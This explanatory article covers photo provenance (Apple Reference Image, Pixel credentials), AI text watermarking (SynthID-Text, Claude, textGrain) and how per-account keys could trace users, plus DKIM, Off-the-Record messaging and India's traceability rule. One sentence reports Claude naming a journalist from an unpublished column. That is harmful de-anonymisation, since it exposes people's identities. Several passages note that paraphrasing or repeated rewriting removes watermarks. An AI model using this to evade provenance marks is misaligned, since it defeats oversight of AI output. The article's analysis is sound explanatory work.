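Suppose a forger makes one iPhone's sensor sign false pixels and produces 300 fake photos before anyone notices. Apple now needs to cancel every photo from that sensor, but the published files don't show which photos came from the same sensor, so somebody must have kept a list of them.

In a passage quoted by Schneier, Apple says its revocation service "must maintain a private record of photo GUIDs and associated sensors" (GUIDs are unique photo IDs). According to Apple, the service never has access to the pictures, and the public has no access to the record. A viewer's phone or computer checks whether a photo is still valid against a list stored on the device. This has an advantage over looking up a credential in an online repository because nobody learns which photo the viewer is looking at.

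Apple can use the record to link photos that the public cannot. If an investigator gave Apple the ID of an anonymous photo, Apple could look up which sensor took it and which other photo IDs came from that sensor. The factory record could connect the sensor to a phone, and sales or account records might connect the phone to a person. An investigator who had seized a phone could also ask for the IDs of all the reference images it had produced. These searches are hypothetical, and Apple describes the record only as a tool for revocation, but a court can order a company to search information it holds.

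Google's design has the opposite problem, because revoking one certificate cancels only one photo. To cancel all the photos from a compromised Pixel, Google would need to know which certificates that phone had received. Lynch and Hanna say that not even Google can use the credentials to link a user's images. If that is right, Google cannot cancel them as a group. It could still refuse new certificates to a phone that failed the attestation check, but the earlier fakes would remain in circulation.

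| | One certificate per camera | Pixel 10 | Apple Reference Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the public link two photos? | Yes | Not by their signing keys | Not by their signatures, according to Apple |
| Can the company link them? | Yes | No, according to Google | Yes, through the revocation record |
| Can the issuer cancel all photos from one device? | Yes, by revoking one certificate | Only if it can identify all the device's certificates | Yes |

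A company could compromise by deleting its records after, say, a year. Photographers would then be safe from later searches, but the company could no longer cancel all of a device's older photos if it discovered fraud after the deletion. It could also split the record with an independent organisation, so that neither could identify a sensor's photos alone. Group signatures, a cryptographic method that lets someone sign as an unnamed member of a group, offer other ways to divide the power to identify photos.

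A list of revoked photos can suggest which ones came from the same phone. If 300 new IDs appeared on it overnight, an observer might guess that one phone took all 300 photos. Apple says it can revoke a device's images without revealing which ones came from the same sensor.

Apple could revoke genuine photos by mistake. Private Cloud Compute gives each image a confidence score, based on whether the raw data look like the output of a genuine Apple sensor. Gregory reports that Apple also keeps a running score for each camera, and can revoke all of that camera's images if they differ too much from what its sensor should produce. The score comes from an AI model whose workings Apple keeps secret. Gregory finds the secrecy defensible, because forgers could use the details to defeat the check. But an honest photographer with a faulty sensor might lose the proof for all her pictures, and she would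 have difficulty challenging a score that nobody outside Apple can reproduce.

One of Schneier's readers worried that somebody could declare a journalist's phone compromised to discredit the evidence on it. There is no sign that this has happened. A revoked photo may still be genuine, but people who see the warning may not believe the photo.

### What the cryptography guarantees

How much a photographer has to trust each company depends on who is looking for her:

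| Who is looking | One certificate per camera | Pixel 10 | Apple Reference Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone with the published photo | The certificate, and every other photo that has it | A certificate found on no other photo | Apple's signature and the range of capture times |
| The manufacturer | Possibly the serial number and the registered buyer | Certificate requests and attestations | Photo IDs, the sensor behind each one and the results of the checks |
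| A cloud operator | Nothing if the camera works offline; otherwise, a time-stamp or certificate-status service sees a network address | Google's certificate servers see a network address but do not need the photo | Private Cloud Compute processes the full photo, which Apple says its staff cannot see |
| Someone holding the device | Can take a test photo and compare certificates | Can find stored photos, but a test photo gets a new certificate | Can find stored photos, undeveloped negatives and recently deleted ones |

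Outsiders can check part of this themselves. Anyone with two Pixel photos can compare their public keys, and if the keys differ, no later change in Google's policy can make them match. Researchers can also examine published reference images for a serial number or any other value that differs from phone to phone.

Users cannot check what data the companies store. Google's promise not to log network addresses depends on how it runs its servers, and a photo looks the same whether or not Google keeps that promise. Apple's promise to keep the revocation record private also depends on its conduct. A new law or a business decision could lead either company to change its practice for future photos without users noticing.

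Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* sets out rules for a design that falls somewhere in between. The servers must not give Apple's staff any special access that bypasses the privacy protections, even during a serious breakdown. An attacker must not be able to target one person's data without attacking the whole system. Apple also lets outside experts examine the software that develops the photos. This gives photographers stronger assurance than a privacy policy, although most will have to rely on the experts.

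Outside auditors have also examined Apple's security, processing integrity and confidentiality controls over the system that sets up these servers. Their report, which Apple (2026) published, covers May 2025 to April 2026. That period ended more than four months before Reference Image came out, so the report provides little information about the new feature.

These safeguards protect the picture while Apple's servers develop it. They do much less to protect the link between the photo and the phone, because the revocation service has to keep that link afterward. According to the notice MacRumors found, Apple itself receives sensor data, a hash and the results of the checks, but not the raw photo. A whistleblower may worry more about the sensor data than the photo, because she is going to publish the photo anyway.

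### Gregory's assessment and the objections

Gregory considers Apple's design the most reliable method yet for showing that a photo depicts something real. He also welcomes Apple's plan for dealing with failures and its decision not to require location data, which could endanger the photographer and is often inaccurate. His assessment carries some weight because he worked on C2PA and has no obvious reason to favour a rival system. He still has questions, such as whether Apple's fraud checks detect a photo taken of a screen, which its technical description does not specify.

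InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that software developers raised the same point about screens and also objected that the photographer's anonymity depends on Apple's cloud. One of Schneier's readers similarly complained that photographers no longer have to vouch for their pictures but have to upload them to Apple so that Apple can vouch for them.

The objection is correct because only Apple can turn a negative that identifies the phone into an image that does not. If Apple refuses to develop the negative or a government blocks the service, the photographer can either share a file that may contain her serial number or do without the proof. The Pixel depends on Google for certificates, but it signs the picture on the phone without having to send it to anyone.

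One of Apple's two criticisms of systems based on C2PA is that they attach provenance data after the capture, so an attacker can interfere before the signature or at any later editing step, and viewers may not notice. Google's description of Pixel Camera partly supports this. The app has the highest security rating that C2PA's conformance programme currently offers, but Lynch and Hanna acknowledge that its credentials are only as reliable as the app and the operating system. They say Google is working with C2PA on future ratings that would extend the protection deeper into the hardware.

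The other criticism is that such systems can tie a picture to a device or a person. This is true of some products, including any camera that reuses its certificate. But Apple overstates the problem when it says that other companies' solutions require photographers or institutions to vouch for images with their own credentials. The Pixel uses C2PA without asking the photographer for a name or a login, and Google described the phone's one-time certificates a year before Apple published its criticism.

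One of Schneier's readers asked why Apple had not used C2PA, since an open standard would work with other companies' products. Apple does let other companies' apps display reference images on its own operating systems, according to its press release announcing the phone (Apple, 2026). But C2PA can also record how a newspaper edited a photo before publication, whereas a reference image shows the photo before editing and readers have to compare the two versions themselves.

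### Where Reference Image is unavailable

Apple did not offer Reference Image in China when the iPhone 18 Pro went on sale in September 2026. MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro Introduces 'Apple Reference Image' to Verify Photo Authenticity* (2026) gives "regulatory requirements" as the reason. Apple did not say which requirements it meant and did not immediately reply to Gizmodo's request for comment.

In the European Union, iPhone 18 Pro owners could not take photos in Reference mode at launch, but people there could develop and view reference images on devices running Apple's latest software. Neither outlet reported a reason for the restriction.

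## Can the hidden mark in AI-written text be traced to its user?

AI companies have begun to hide a mark in the wording of the text their models write. Detecting the mark shows that a company's model was probably involved, but not which customer used it. The company would be able to trace the text to a customer if it encoded account numbers in the mark or gave each account its own secret key.

This kind of mark is a pattern in the choice of words, so it stays with the words even in a chat message or a printed letter. It adds nothing to the text, unlike C2PA's credentials for plain text, which use invisible characters.

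### A tournament between words

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Google, which makes Gemini, both use versions of SynthID-Text, a method from Google DeepMind. It works at the moment when a model chooses its next word. (Models actually choose tokens, which can be whole words or parts of words, but whole words make the example simpler.)

A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and the software normally uses a random number to pick one. After "The morning was cold and", a model might give *grey* a probability of 50%, *windy* 30% and *overcast* 20%. SynthID-Text keeps these probabilities but replaces the random pick with a tournament.

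*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes these steps. In each round, the software uses a secret key and the last four words, here *morning was cold and*, to calculate a score of 0 or 1 for every word. The scores look random without the key, but anyone who has it can recalculate them later from the text alone.

Next, the software draws candidates according to the model's probabilities. A tournament of two rounds needs four candidates, and one of *m* rounds needs 2ᵐ. The same word can come up more than once. Suppose the four candidates are *grey*, *overcast*, *windy* and *grey* again, with these scores:

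| Word | Score in round 1 | Score in round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| grey | 1 | 0 |
| windy | 1 | 1 |
| overcast | 0 | 1 |

In the first round, *grey* beats *overcast* by 1 to 0. *Windy* ties with the second *grey* at 1 to 1, so the software picks between them at random. If *windy* wins, it then beats *grey* by 1 to 0 in the second round, and the model writes "The morning was cold and windy".

If the preceding four words were different, the scores would be different too, and *grey* might win. Averaged over all the possible scores, each word's chance of winning equals its original probability, so *grey* still comes up half the time. A word that makes no sense in the sentence will almost never be among the candidates. If only one word is right, all four candidates will be that word, and the key won't affect the choice.

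Dathathri and colleagues generally use 30 rounds. Running the full tournament would require more than a billion candidates for each word, but software can calculate its effect on the probabilities without drawing them all. The 30 rounds slowed text generation by 0.57% in their test on a small model.

### From one word to a whole text

*Windy* scored 1 in both rounds, but a quarter of all words would do so by chance, so this doesn't prove that the text is marked. For each word in the text, the detector therefore recalculates the scores from the key and the four words before it, then averages all the scores. Text written without the key averages about 0.5, and marked text averages higher because words with high scores tend to win.

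Suppose that marked text averages 0.6 and the tournament has two rounds. A passage of 200 words has 400 scores, so the detector expects a total of about 240 if the passage is marked and 200 if it is not. Unmarked text would reach 240 by luck less than once in 20,000 times. A message of 20 words has only 40 scores, and the comparison is between 24 and 20. Unmarked text would reach 24 about 13% of the time, so the detector could say very little. (These figures treat every score as an independent coin toss, which is only roughly true of real text.)

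Editing weakens the mark gradually. Replacing one word changes the scores of that word and the next four, because the detector calculates each word's score using the four words before it. The rest of the passage still carries the mark. A complete rewrite removes it, and having another AI model paraphrase the text usually does too.

Detecting the mark requires the key and the text, but not the model, the conversation or the customer's name. In this respect, the method is better for privacy than an alternative in which a company stores everything its model writes and searches the archive for matches. Dathathri and colleagues note that this alternative raises a privacy problem because the company would have to keep every user's exchanges.

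### Which text Claude marks

Anthropic marks text from every Claude model launched since 2 August 2026, when the EU's AI Act began requiring it, and has been adding the mark to older models. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now lists 19 models. The mark appears in text from the Claude apps, Anthropic's coding tool and other companies' products that use Claude, including those that access it through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. For six of the older models, the mark may be unreliable if a developer has changed the settings that control how randomly the model chooses words.

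Users cannot turn the mark off, according to *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026), a paper on the deployment and the public reaction. The mark also applies to users outside Europe. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the company does not yet have a durable way to limit marking to one region.

A text contains more of the mark when Claude chose more of its words. If Ana writes a statement and asks Claude to correct only the grammar and punctuation, nearly all the words are still hers, and the few corrections may contain too little of the mark to detect. If she asks Claude to translate the statement, Claude chooses every word and the translation is marked, even though every idea in it is hers. Computer code and factual passages contain less of the mark than other prose because they leave Claude fewer choices of wording.

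Early reports did not make this distinction. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned communications staff that using Claude to clean up, translate or format a press release could stamp it with an AI signature. This is a real possibility for a translation but much less likely for a light proofread. Either way, the detector can show only that Claude was probably involved, not whether it wrote the text or heavily edited it.

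Anthropic says that no one could recover information about a user, an organisation or a chat from the mark or its key. This is consistent with the method, because the tournament depends on the model's probabilities, the key, the preceding words and some random draws, none of which has to differ between customers.

The statement would be false if Anthropic used a different key for each customer. Outsiders cannot inspect the keys, but researchers could look for signs of this by having Claude complete the same sentence thousands of times on two accounts. If the accounts share a key, both will favour the same next words after the same four preceding words; if not, the favoured words will differ. This test could expose a policy of one key per account, but it could not rule out a special key for a single customer whose account the researchers did not control.

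### Who can check a text

Anthropic currently offers text detection as a private preview. Organisations have to apply, and those eligible include regulators, law enforcement, media companies, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and civil-society groups in the EU. Some businesses can also get access if they have to check marks on their own Claude output. Anthropic plans to widen access, but Aremu, Zhang and Lukas (2026) point out in *Watermarking Should Be Treated as a Monitoring Primitive* that restricting access controls who can use a detector, not what they do with it.

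A police force with access to the watermark detector could submit an anonymous threat or leak and learn how likely it is that Claude was involved. The result would not include the user's name, but the police would learn which company might have it. If Anthropic still had the conversation in its records, a court could order it to search for the text and identify the account. That search would not require a watermark, but detecting one would give the police a reason to request the search.

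This scenario is hypothetical, and whether it would work depends on how long the company keeps conversations. The Next Web's *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one* (2026) cites a review in which Stanford researchers examined the privacy policies of six large American AI developers. They found that all six used customers' chats for training by default and that some kept them indefinitely. For someone worried about being identified, the chat history may therefore be a greater risk than the mark.

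### What OpenAI and Google do

OpenAI started later and marks less text. In October 2026 it announced a watermark called textGrain for ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, in the European Union. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* that the watermark covers eligible users in the EU, while businesses that build on OpenAI's models can choose it anywhere in the world. Researchers get access to the detector first, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*. OpenAI found in its own tests that editing can weaken the mark, as Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*.

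TextGrain also uses secret random numbers to influence the choice of words, but it limits their influence to a share of the entropy, a measure of how uncertain the next word is. The mark has almost no influence when the model is nearly sure of the next word, and more when many words would fit. A smaller share leaves more of the ordinary randomness in place but produces a fainter pattern. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) analyses this trade-off and reaches the conclusion stated in its title.

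Google has marked text from Gemini since 2024, longer than either of the others. In October 2026 it opened its SynthID Detector to the public, as Kohli (2026) announced in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*. But the detector is for images, video and audio, according to Constantin (2026) in *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio*, so readers can't use it to check text.

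| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method for text | A version of SynthID-Text | textGrain | SynthID-Text |
| Where it applies | Supported Claude models worldwide | ChatGPT and Codex for eligible EU users; optional for developers worldwide | Gemini |
| Who can check | Approved organisations | Researchers first | The public detector covers other media |

Checking for a mark also carries a privacy risk, because people have to send the material to the detector, which is usually run by the company that holds the key. Google's public tool deletes an upload after returning the result but keeps a "media signature" for 24 hours, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*. A journalist would want to know the equivalent rule for text before submitting a confidential document.

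### Hiding an account number in the text

The marks described so far are all zero-bit, but a company could use a multi-bit watermark to carry an account number. A watermark of *n* bits can distinguish 2ⁿ accounts. A service with a billion users would need 30 bits, since 29 bits allow for about 537 million accounts and 30 allow for about 1.07 billion.

A company could adapt the tournament to encode the user's account number in the text. It would write the number as 30 binary digits and use two keys, one for 0 and one for 1. For each new word, the preceding words would determine which of the 30 digits to encode, and the value of that digit would determine which key scores the candidates. The detector would later sort the words into 30 groups, one for each digit, and recover each digit by checking which key gave its group the higher total.

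Suppose Ana uses such a model to write a 600-word article, then publishes it. Each of the number's 30 digits gets about 20 words. With two rounds and an average score of 0.6, as before, the detector would misread about 18% of the digits, or five or six of them. In a 6,000-word report, each digit would get about 200 words, and the detector would recover the complete number about 94% of the time.

A single misread digit could do serious harm. With a billion accounts, more than nine in ten possible numbers are assigned to someone, so a wrong number would usually belong to an innocent customer. A careful company would add digits to catch errors, which would require more text, or use more rounds to get more evidence from each word.

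### One key for each account

A company can also identify users with a zero-bit watermark if it gives each account a different key. The text then contains no number. The company keeps a list of which key belongs to whom and tests the text with every key to find the one that matches.

False matches increase with the number of keys. Suppose a company has a million accounts, and each key's detector wrongly matches 1% of texts. An unmarked text would match about 10,000 accounts. The company could require a higher score, but even a marked text may not reach it if it is short. In the earlier example, a marked passage of 200 words had an expected total of 240, which about 40 of the million wrong keys would reach by chance. With 1,000 words, the right key's expected total would be 1,200 out of 2,000, which a wrong key would practically never reach.

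A system like this might identify one person among a million from a long report but fail with a short post. But investigators often have far fewer suspects. If a leaked memo could have come from only 20 staff accounts, testing an unrelated text with all 20 keys would produce at least one false match 18% of the time, even at the lax 1% setting.

Companies could also assign each organisation its own key. A ministry's key would then show that an anonymous text came from one of the ministry's accounts, but not which one. That may be enough to start an internal investigation.

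### An experiment with 16 key holders

Aremu and colleagues tested how well separate keys identify their holders. Their position paper, accepted for NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI research conference, covers nine zero-bit methods for text, including SynthID-Text, and three for images. Up to 16 simulated customers each had their own key, and all of them gave the model the same prompts so that differences in subject matter could not identify them.

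The first test simulated a search by a company, or by an authority with the company's help, that had the detectors and the list of keys. The searcher tried every key on each text or image and chose the one with the highest score, if that score passed a threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate. With 16 key holders, every method identified the right one at least 96% of the time.

The second test simulated an outsider who had no keys or detector. This outsider collected samples whose source was known and trained a program to recognise each customer's output. Aremu and colleagues tried this with one text method, KGW, and one image method, Tree-Ring. KGW uses the key and the preceding word to divide the vocabulary into two halves, then makes the words in one half more likely. A customer's key might therefore make *large* more likely than *big* after the word *very*. Over thousands of samples,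 such patterns become recognisable.

| What the observer had | Method | Correct among 16 key holders |
|---|---|---|
| Detectors and the list of keys | All 12 | At least 96% |
| 100 labelled samples per holder | KGW text | 11.3% |
| 4,000 labelled samples per holder | KGW text | 73.0% |
| 4,000 labelled samples per holder | Tree-Ring images | 91.0% |
| Labelled samples, but all holders shared one key | KGW and Tree-Ring | Close to chance, which is 6.25% |

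The shared-key result is the most reassuring for Claude's users. When everyone had the same key, the program could not tell them apart, and it also failed when there was no watermark. This supports Anthropic's claim that its mark does not identify people, as long as its users share a key. People can still be identified without a watermark. SFist (2026) reported that Claude had named a journalist from 125 words of a column she had never published.

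The results for outsiders are harder to apply to real services. Few people publish 4,000 AI-written texts under their own name, and the experiment had only 16 customers, while a real service can have millions. KGW was set to use only one preceding word, whereas SynthID-Text, in the version its inventors tested, uses four. An outsider would see any particular four-word sequence much less often than a single word, which should make the preferences harder to learn. Aremu and colleagues did not test this, or whether identification survives paraphrasing. The image figure should also be read with caution, because the customers' "keys" differed in the shape and size of the hidden pattern as well as in a secret number.

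Even a good result can mislead when the person sought wrote few of the texts being searched. In another test, the program found all 100 texts by one customer, but it also wrongly flagged 48 of 1,500 texts by others, or 3.2%. If the same error rate applied to 100,000 anonymous posts, 100 of them by the customer, the program would flag about 3,300, and only 3% of those would be the customer's.

Aremu and colleagues anticipate the objection that a company can already identify its customers from its logs. They reply that logs stay with the company, while a watermark stays in the text wherever someone publishes it. If a company deleted Ana's chats after a month but kept its list of individual keys, it could still connect an article she published years later to her account. An authority that obtained the keys for one investigation could later use them for others.

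The paper describes a capability and does not report anyone using it for surveillance. It recommends that companies disclose how many customers share a key, how long they keep the same key and who can use the detectors. Changing keys every month, for example, would prevent someone from linking a customer's texts across months, unless that person could get the list connecting old keys to new ones.

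### Objections to marking everyone's text

Anthropic's announcement drew strong criticism in August 2026. *Watermarks Without Verification* calls the deployment the largest real-world test so far of how the public reacts to AI watermarks. The most prominent complaint was that the watermark would damage code. Anthropic replied that there is no choice for the watermark to influence where a program needs an exact term, and that it mainly affects things like comments.

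John Gruber made a similar complaint about prose in *Anthropic's 'Watermark' Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing*, published on Daring Fireball. He argued that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing, so a method that picks words for any reason other than quality must make the writing worse. But he was describing a method that favours words from a secret list, like KGW. SynthID-Text can keep each word's average probability unchanged, and the software would choose between words at random even without it. Google compared about 20 million marked and unmarked Gemini answers, and the shares of positive and negative ratings differed by no more than 0.02%. Gruber fairly points out that nobody gives an answer a thumbs-down for naming the wrong tropical fruit. Better evidence comes from raters who compared answers to 3,000 questions side by side and also found no significant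 difference.

Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, raises an objection about private writing that is harder to dismiss, citing "your right to private thoughts free of a digital trail". Claude marks everything, including conversations that only the user will ever read. Anthropic says the mark contains nothing about the user. If that is true, the mark by itself creates no trail leading to her. But it can still reveal that she used Claude to word a resignation letter or a message of condolence, which she may not want the recipient to be able to find out. She cannot opt out of the marking.

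People who write in a second language have more at stake. Anda Bologa, writing for the policy institute CEPA, describes an analyst who spends a week on research, builds the argument herself and then asks an AI to make her English sound natural. Every word may then come from the model, and an employer who finds the mark could conclude that she did not do the work. The Decoder (2024) reported that OpenAI had mentioned a similar concern when it held back an earlier text watermark.

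The analyst's problem differs from the known one with detectors that guess from style, which may wrongly flag writing by non-native speakers more often. Here the employer would misinterpret a correct finding that an AI had chosen the words. Anthropic says that a mark shows processing, not authorship, and that light proofreading may leave no detectable mark. The second point helps people who need a few commas corrected, but not the analyst or anyone who writes in their own language and has Claude translate.

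Supporters answer that readers have a legitimate interest in knowing whether a text reflects a person's own thinking, and that marks help AI companies avoid training new models on the output of old ones. The Next Web quotes both arguments. Neither argument requires the mark to identify a user, so a shared key works as well as individual keys for both purposes.

The investor Bill Gurley objected to Anthropic's control of the detector, arguing that if only Anthropic can read the mark, the company becomes "judge, jury, and prosecutor". Anthropic promised a free detection service that anyone could use. Stellman noted in November, more than three months after that promise, that most people still could not test a text for Claude's mark.

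*Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (2026) explains why AI companies tightly control their detectors and keys.

The current arrangement can put an accused person at a disadvantage. A university can apply for access and check a student's essay, but the student cannot apply as an individual to repeat the test. She may also have no way of knowing how often the test is wrong. In August, The Next Web noted that Anthropic had published no figures for false positives or false negatives.

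If the detector were open to everyone, someone who wanted to hide the use of AI could keep rewriting a text until the mark disappeared, and a forger could test whether he had imitated the mark in text that Claude never wrote. Google bars bulk queries on its public detector for media other than text, which slows this trial and error. A similar limit on a text detector would still let a student check her own essay.

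## What happened when email, phone calls and private messages became traceable?

Email providers, phone companies and printer makers put marks of origin on ordinary communication long before AI companies did. Engineers designed digital signatures on email to stop forged messages before they reached the inbox, but journalists and hackers later used them to prove that stolen messages were genuine. Printer makers added their marks to catch counterfeiters, but the marks can also show when a leaked document was printed. The phone regulator has followed call signatures with a proposal to collect every customer's identity. India wants messaging services to trace messages to their first sender, but a challenge to that rule has been in court since 2021.

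### A signature against spam

Email's original design let any server write any name in the sender line, so a spammer could pose as the recipient's bank. DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) addresses this with a signature from the sender's mail server. Under the standard, *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures* (Crocker, Hansen and Kucherawy, 2011), the owner of a domain claims only "some responsibility" for a message.

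Suppose Ana emails Ben from her account at a small company. The company's server hashes the body and puts the hash in a new header line, along with the company's domain and a label for the signing key. It then signs that line together with others, such as the sender, date and subject. Ben's mail server uses the domain and label to find the matching public key in the domain name system, the internet's public directory of domains, and checks the signature. A valid signature shows the spam filter that the company took responsibility for the email and that nobody changed the signed parts on the way.

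The filter needs this information for only a few hours, or perhaps days if delivery is slow. But the signature stays in Ben's mailbox with the message, and anyone who copies the mailbox gets both. The cryptographer Matthew Green writes in *Ok Google*, a 2020 post on his blog Cryptography Engineering, that DKIM's designers did not intend to create lasting proof and that nobody discussed whether doing so was a good idea.

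At first, the keys used to sign email were too weak for a signature to serve as lasting evidence of who sent a message. In 2012 the researcher Zachary Harris showed that he could crack the 512-bit keys of Google and several other companies within hours on rented computers, and forged emails from Google's founders. The companies switched to longer keys, which ended the forgeries but also made every signed email evidence that would hold up for years.

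### The Podesta emails

In October 2016, WikiLeaks began publishing emails that hackers had stolen from the Gmail account of John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. One suggested that Donna Brazile, a senior Democrat, had given the campaign early access to debate questions. Brazile questioned whether the email was authentic. In response, *Yes, we can validate the Wikileaks emails* (2016), by the security blogger Robert Graham of Errata Security, explained how to check the messages with DKIM, and the Brazile email passed the check.

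The Daily Caller News Foundation's *Digital Security Test Shows Podesta Emails UNALTERED By Wikileaks* reported on a wider test of nearly 23,000 of the emails, in which about a quarter passed and another quarter failed. A failure could mean that someone had altered the email, but ProPublica, a news organisation that used DKIM in a later investigation, points out that old messages often fail because the sender's domain has since changed its key. A pass is therefore much stronger evidence than a failure.

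Even a valid DKIM signature does not identify the writer. Jon Callas, who helped design DKIM, objected at the time that the signature is made on behalf of an administrative domain. Callas (2016) explained in *How to prove Wikileaks' emails aren't altered* that a legitimate user of a mail system may be able to forge a message from another user and still get a valid signature. Ana's colleague might forge a message from her in this way if the company's server did not check who was sending it.

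News organisations have relied on the method anyway. According to Green, ProPublica used it in 2017 to check emails from President Trump's lawyer Marc Kasowitz, and the Associated Press used it in 2018 to check leaked emails that connected a Russian lawyer to Donald Trump Jr. In 2020, Graham verified one 2015 email from a laptop said to belong to Hunter Biden. Google had years earlier stopped using the key that signed the email, but other people had kept copies of the public half. One project has since collected about a million public keys and used them to verify old leaks, according to Prove Email's *The DKIM Public Key Archive*.

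In these documented cases, people used an origin check for a new purpose. Whether this was harmful depends on the case. Voters had an interest in the Brazile email, but the same check works on a private person's love letters, and a blackmailer can run it as easily as a newspaper can.

### Publishing the old keys

Green asked Google to change its signing keys every few weeks and publish the old private keys. Anyone could then forge an old Gmail message with a valid signature, so the signature on a stolen message would prove very little.

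In the earlier RSA example, the forger could not sign *Hello*, whose hash was 5, because he did not have Ana's private exponent, 7. Once the 7 is public, he can raise 5 to the 7th power, divide by 33 and use the remainder, 14, as the signature. This signature passes the check because 14³ is 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33. Nobody can then tell whether Ana's server or the forger produced it.

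Spam filters still work, because they check each message before its key is published. But the proposal does not stop a hacker who is already reading Ana's mail from publishing each message while its key is still secret. The hacker could also register each email with a public time-stamping service, and later prove that he had it before anyone could have forged it. Green accepts both points but considers them secondary, since the main danger is a thief who breaks in today and finds ten years of signed mail.

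Some people who run their own mail servers have adopted the idea. The owner of rya.nc changes keys every day and publishes the expired ones, and the developer diziet released a program that automates this (*DKIM*, 2023). People who use these servers gain some deniability, but most people's email is with large providers.

In *KeyForge*, Specter, Park and Green (2019) propose replacing DKIM's signatures with ones that have built-in expiry. A mail server divides time into short periods, such as 15 minutes, and signs with a different private key in each. All these keys derive from one master key through a tree of years, months, days and periods, and a single public key can verify the signatures made with any of them. When a period is safely over, the server publishes its private key. At the end of the day it can instead publish the day's key, from which anyone can calculate all 96 keys for that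 day. The server never has to change its entry in the domain name system, and the design uses 42% less bandwidth per email than DKIM with a 2,048-bit RSA key.

In the second design, TimeForge, the server signs a different statement, which amounts to "either this server sent the message, or it is now past noon". Before noon, only the first half can be true, so Ben's server can rely on it. After noon, anyone can use a public time signal to make the same statement about any message.

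The argument for keeping emails verifiable is that leaks sometimes expose wrongdoing, and reporters have few other ways to test a leak from an anonymous source. Without DKIM, ProPublica would have had to look for another recipient or a technical expert at the mail provider. Publishing the signing keys would also make forgeries easier to pass off. A reader who did not know the keys were public might run a forged old email through a checking tool, see that it passed, and believe it.

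Green answers that mail customers never asked for this feature, and that people who want to sign their emails can use tools made for that. He also thinks lasting proof gives criminals a reason to steal mail, which is plausible, but his examples show only that the proof made stolen mail more useful to publish. His argument about consent is stronger, because a provider can hardly claim that its customers chose to give strangers a way to verify their private emails.

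### Messages that Ben can trust but not prove

PGP, an encryption program from 1991, is one tool for deliberately signing email. If Ana signs a message with her own key, Ben can show it to anyone as evidence that she wrote it, for as long as people trust the key. This is useful for a contract or a software release. But Nikita Borisov, Ian Goldberg and Eric Brewer argued in *Off-the-Record Communication, or, Why Not To Use PGP* (2004) that it gives Ben too much evidence of a private conversation. They wanted online chat to be like two people talking alone in a room, where each knows who is speaking but neither leaves with a signed transcript.

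The Off-the-Record protocol uses signatures only at the start, when Ana's and Ben's programs agree on a shared secret. After that, Ana's program computes a short authentication code from each message and the secret, and Ben's program checks the code by repeating the calculation. Only Ana and Ben have the secret, and Ben knows he didn't write the message, so it must be from Ana. But if he shows the message and code to an editor, the editor can't rule out that Ben computed the code himself.

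The protocol then lets more people forge messages. The programs keep replacing their secrets and send the old authentication keys over the network unencrypted, so anyone who records the conversation could forge messages with valid codes for the period those keys covered. Green's proposal for email applies the same idea to a whole mail provider.

Modern encrypted messengers such as Signal and WhatsApp also use shared secrets instead of a lasting signature on each message. According to rya.nc, the best current designs let a person who knows only Ben's public key fabricate an entire conversation with him that passes the cryptographic checks. This deniability ensures only that the software adds no proof of its own. According to the same site, it isn't known to work as a "get out of jail free" card in any legal system. Courts and employers often believe screenshots, and a seized phone or a witness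 can confirm what Ana wrote.

### India's search for the first sender

In 2021 India's government adopted Rule 4(2) of its Information Technology Rules, which applies to messaging services with more than five million users in the country. If a court or an authorised official orders it, the service must identify the "first originator" of a message, the person who first sent it on the service. The rules now also include a separate requirement to label synthetic media.

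The rule allows orders only for serious offences, such as threats to national security or public order, rape or child sexual abuse material. Officials may not issue one if a less intrusive method would work, and the service does not have to hand over the contents of messages. If the first sender was abroad, the first person to send the message within India counts as the originator.

The law firm Bhatt & Joshi Associates notes that the rule prescribes no method of tracing. WhatsApp, which has more than 530 million Indian users, cannot know in advance which message will interest the police, so it would have to prepare a record for every message to trace one. Indian officials suggested storing a hash of each message with its first sender. But changing a single letter, such as *hello* to *Hello*, produces a different hash, and the person who changed it would be recorded as the first sender of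 a new message. Somebody who copied a rumour from Facebook into WhatsApp would also appear to have started it.

WhatsApp challenged the rule in the Delhi High Court in May 2021. It argued that tracing would infringe the rights to privacy and free speech, put journalists and activists at risk, and might stop clients from confiding in their lawyers, according to Bar and Bench's *Making messages traceable is against privacy, free speech*. At a hearing in April 2024, the company's lawyer said that if it had to break encryption, "then WhatsApp goes", according to Maktoob Media's *We will leave India if told to break encryption*. The judges asked whether other countries had such a rule and heard that none did. According to LawStreet, they also stressed that privacy is not absolute and that the court had to find a balance.

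By then, the Supreme Court had sent related cases from around the country to the same court. The challenge was still pending in August 2026, according to Naregal's *Can India Force WhatsApp To Break End-To-End Encryption?* (2026).

A 2023 case suggests what the police might ask for. A court in the state of Tripura ordered WhatsApp to identify the first sender of a fake resignation letter in the chief minister's name. The state's High Court suspended the order after WhatsApp objected. Such a hoax can disturb public order, but it is far less serious than the terrorism and child abuse that supporters of the rule usually mention. WhatsApp did not trace the letter, so the harm from tracing is still a prediction.

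### What cryptographic tracing can limit

Cryptographers have designed ways to trace a message without letting the service read everyone's messages. *Traceback for End-to-End Encrypted Messaging* (2019), by Nirvan Tyagi, Ian Miers and Thomas Ristenpart, proposes one. If Ana sends a message to Ben, who forwards it to Carla, who forwards it to Dev, each sender's app gives the service an encrypted pointer to the previous step. The service stores the pointers but cannot open them.

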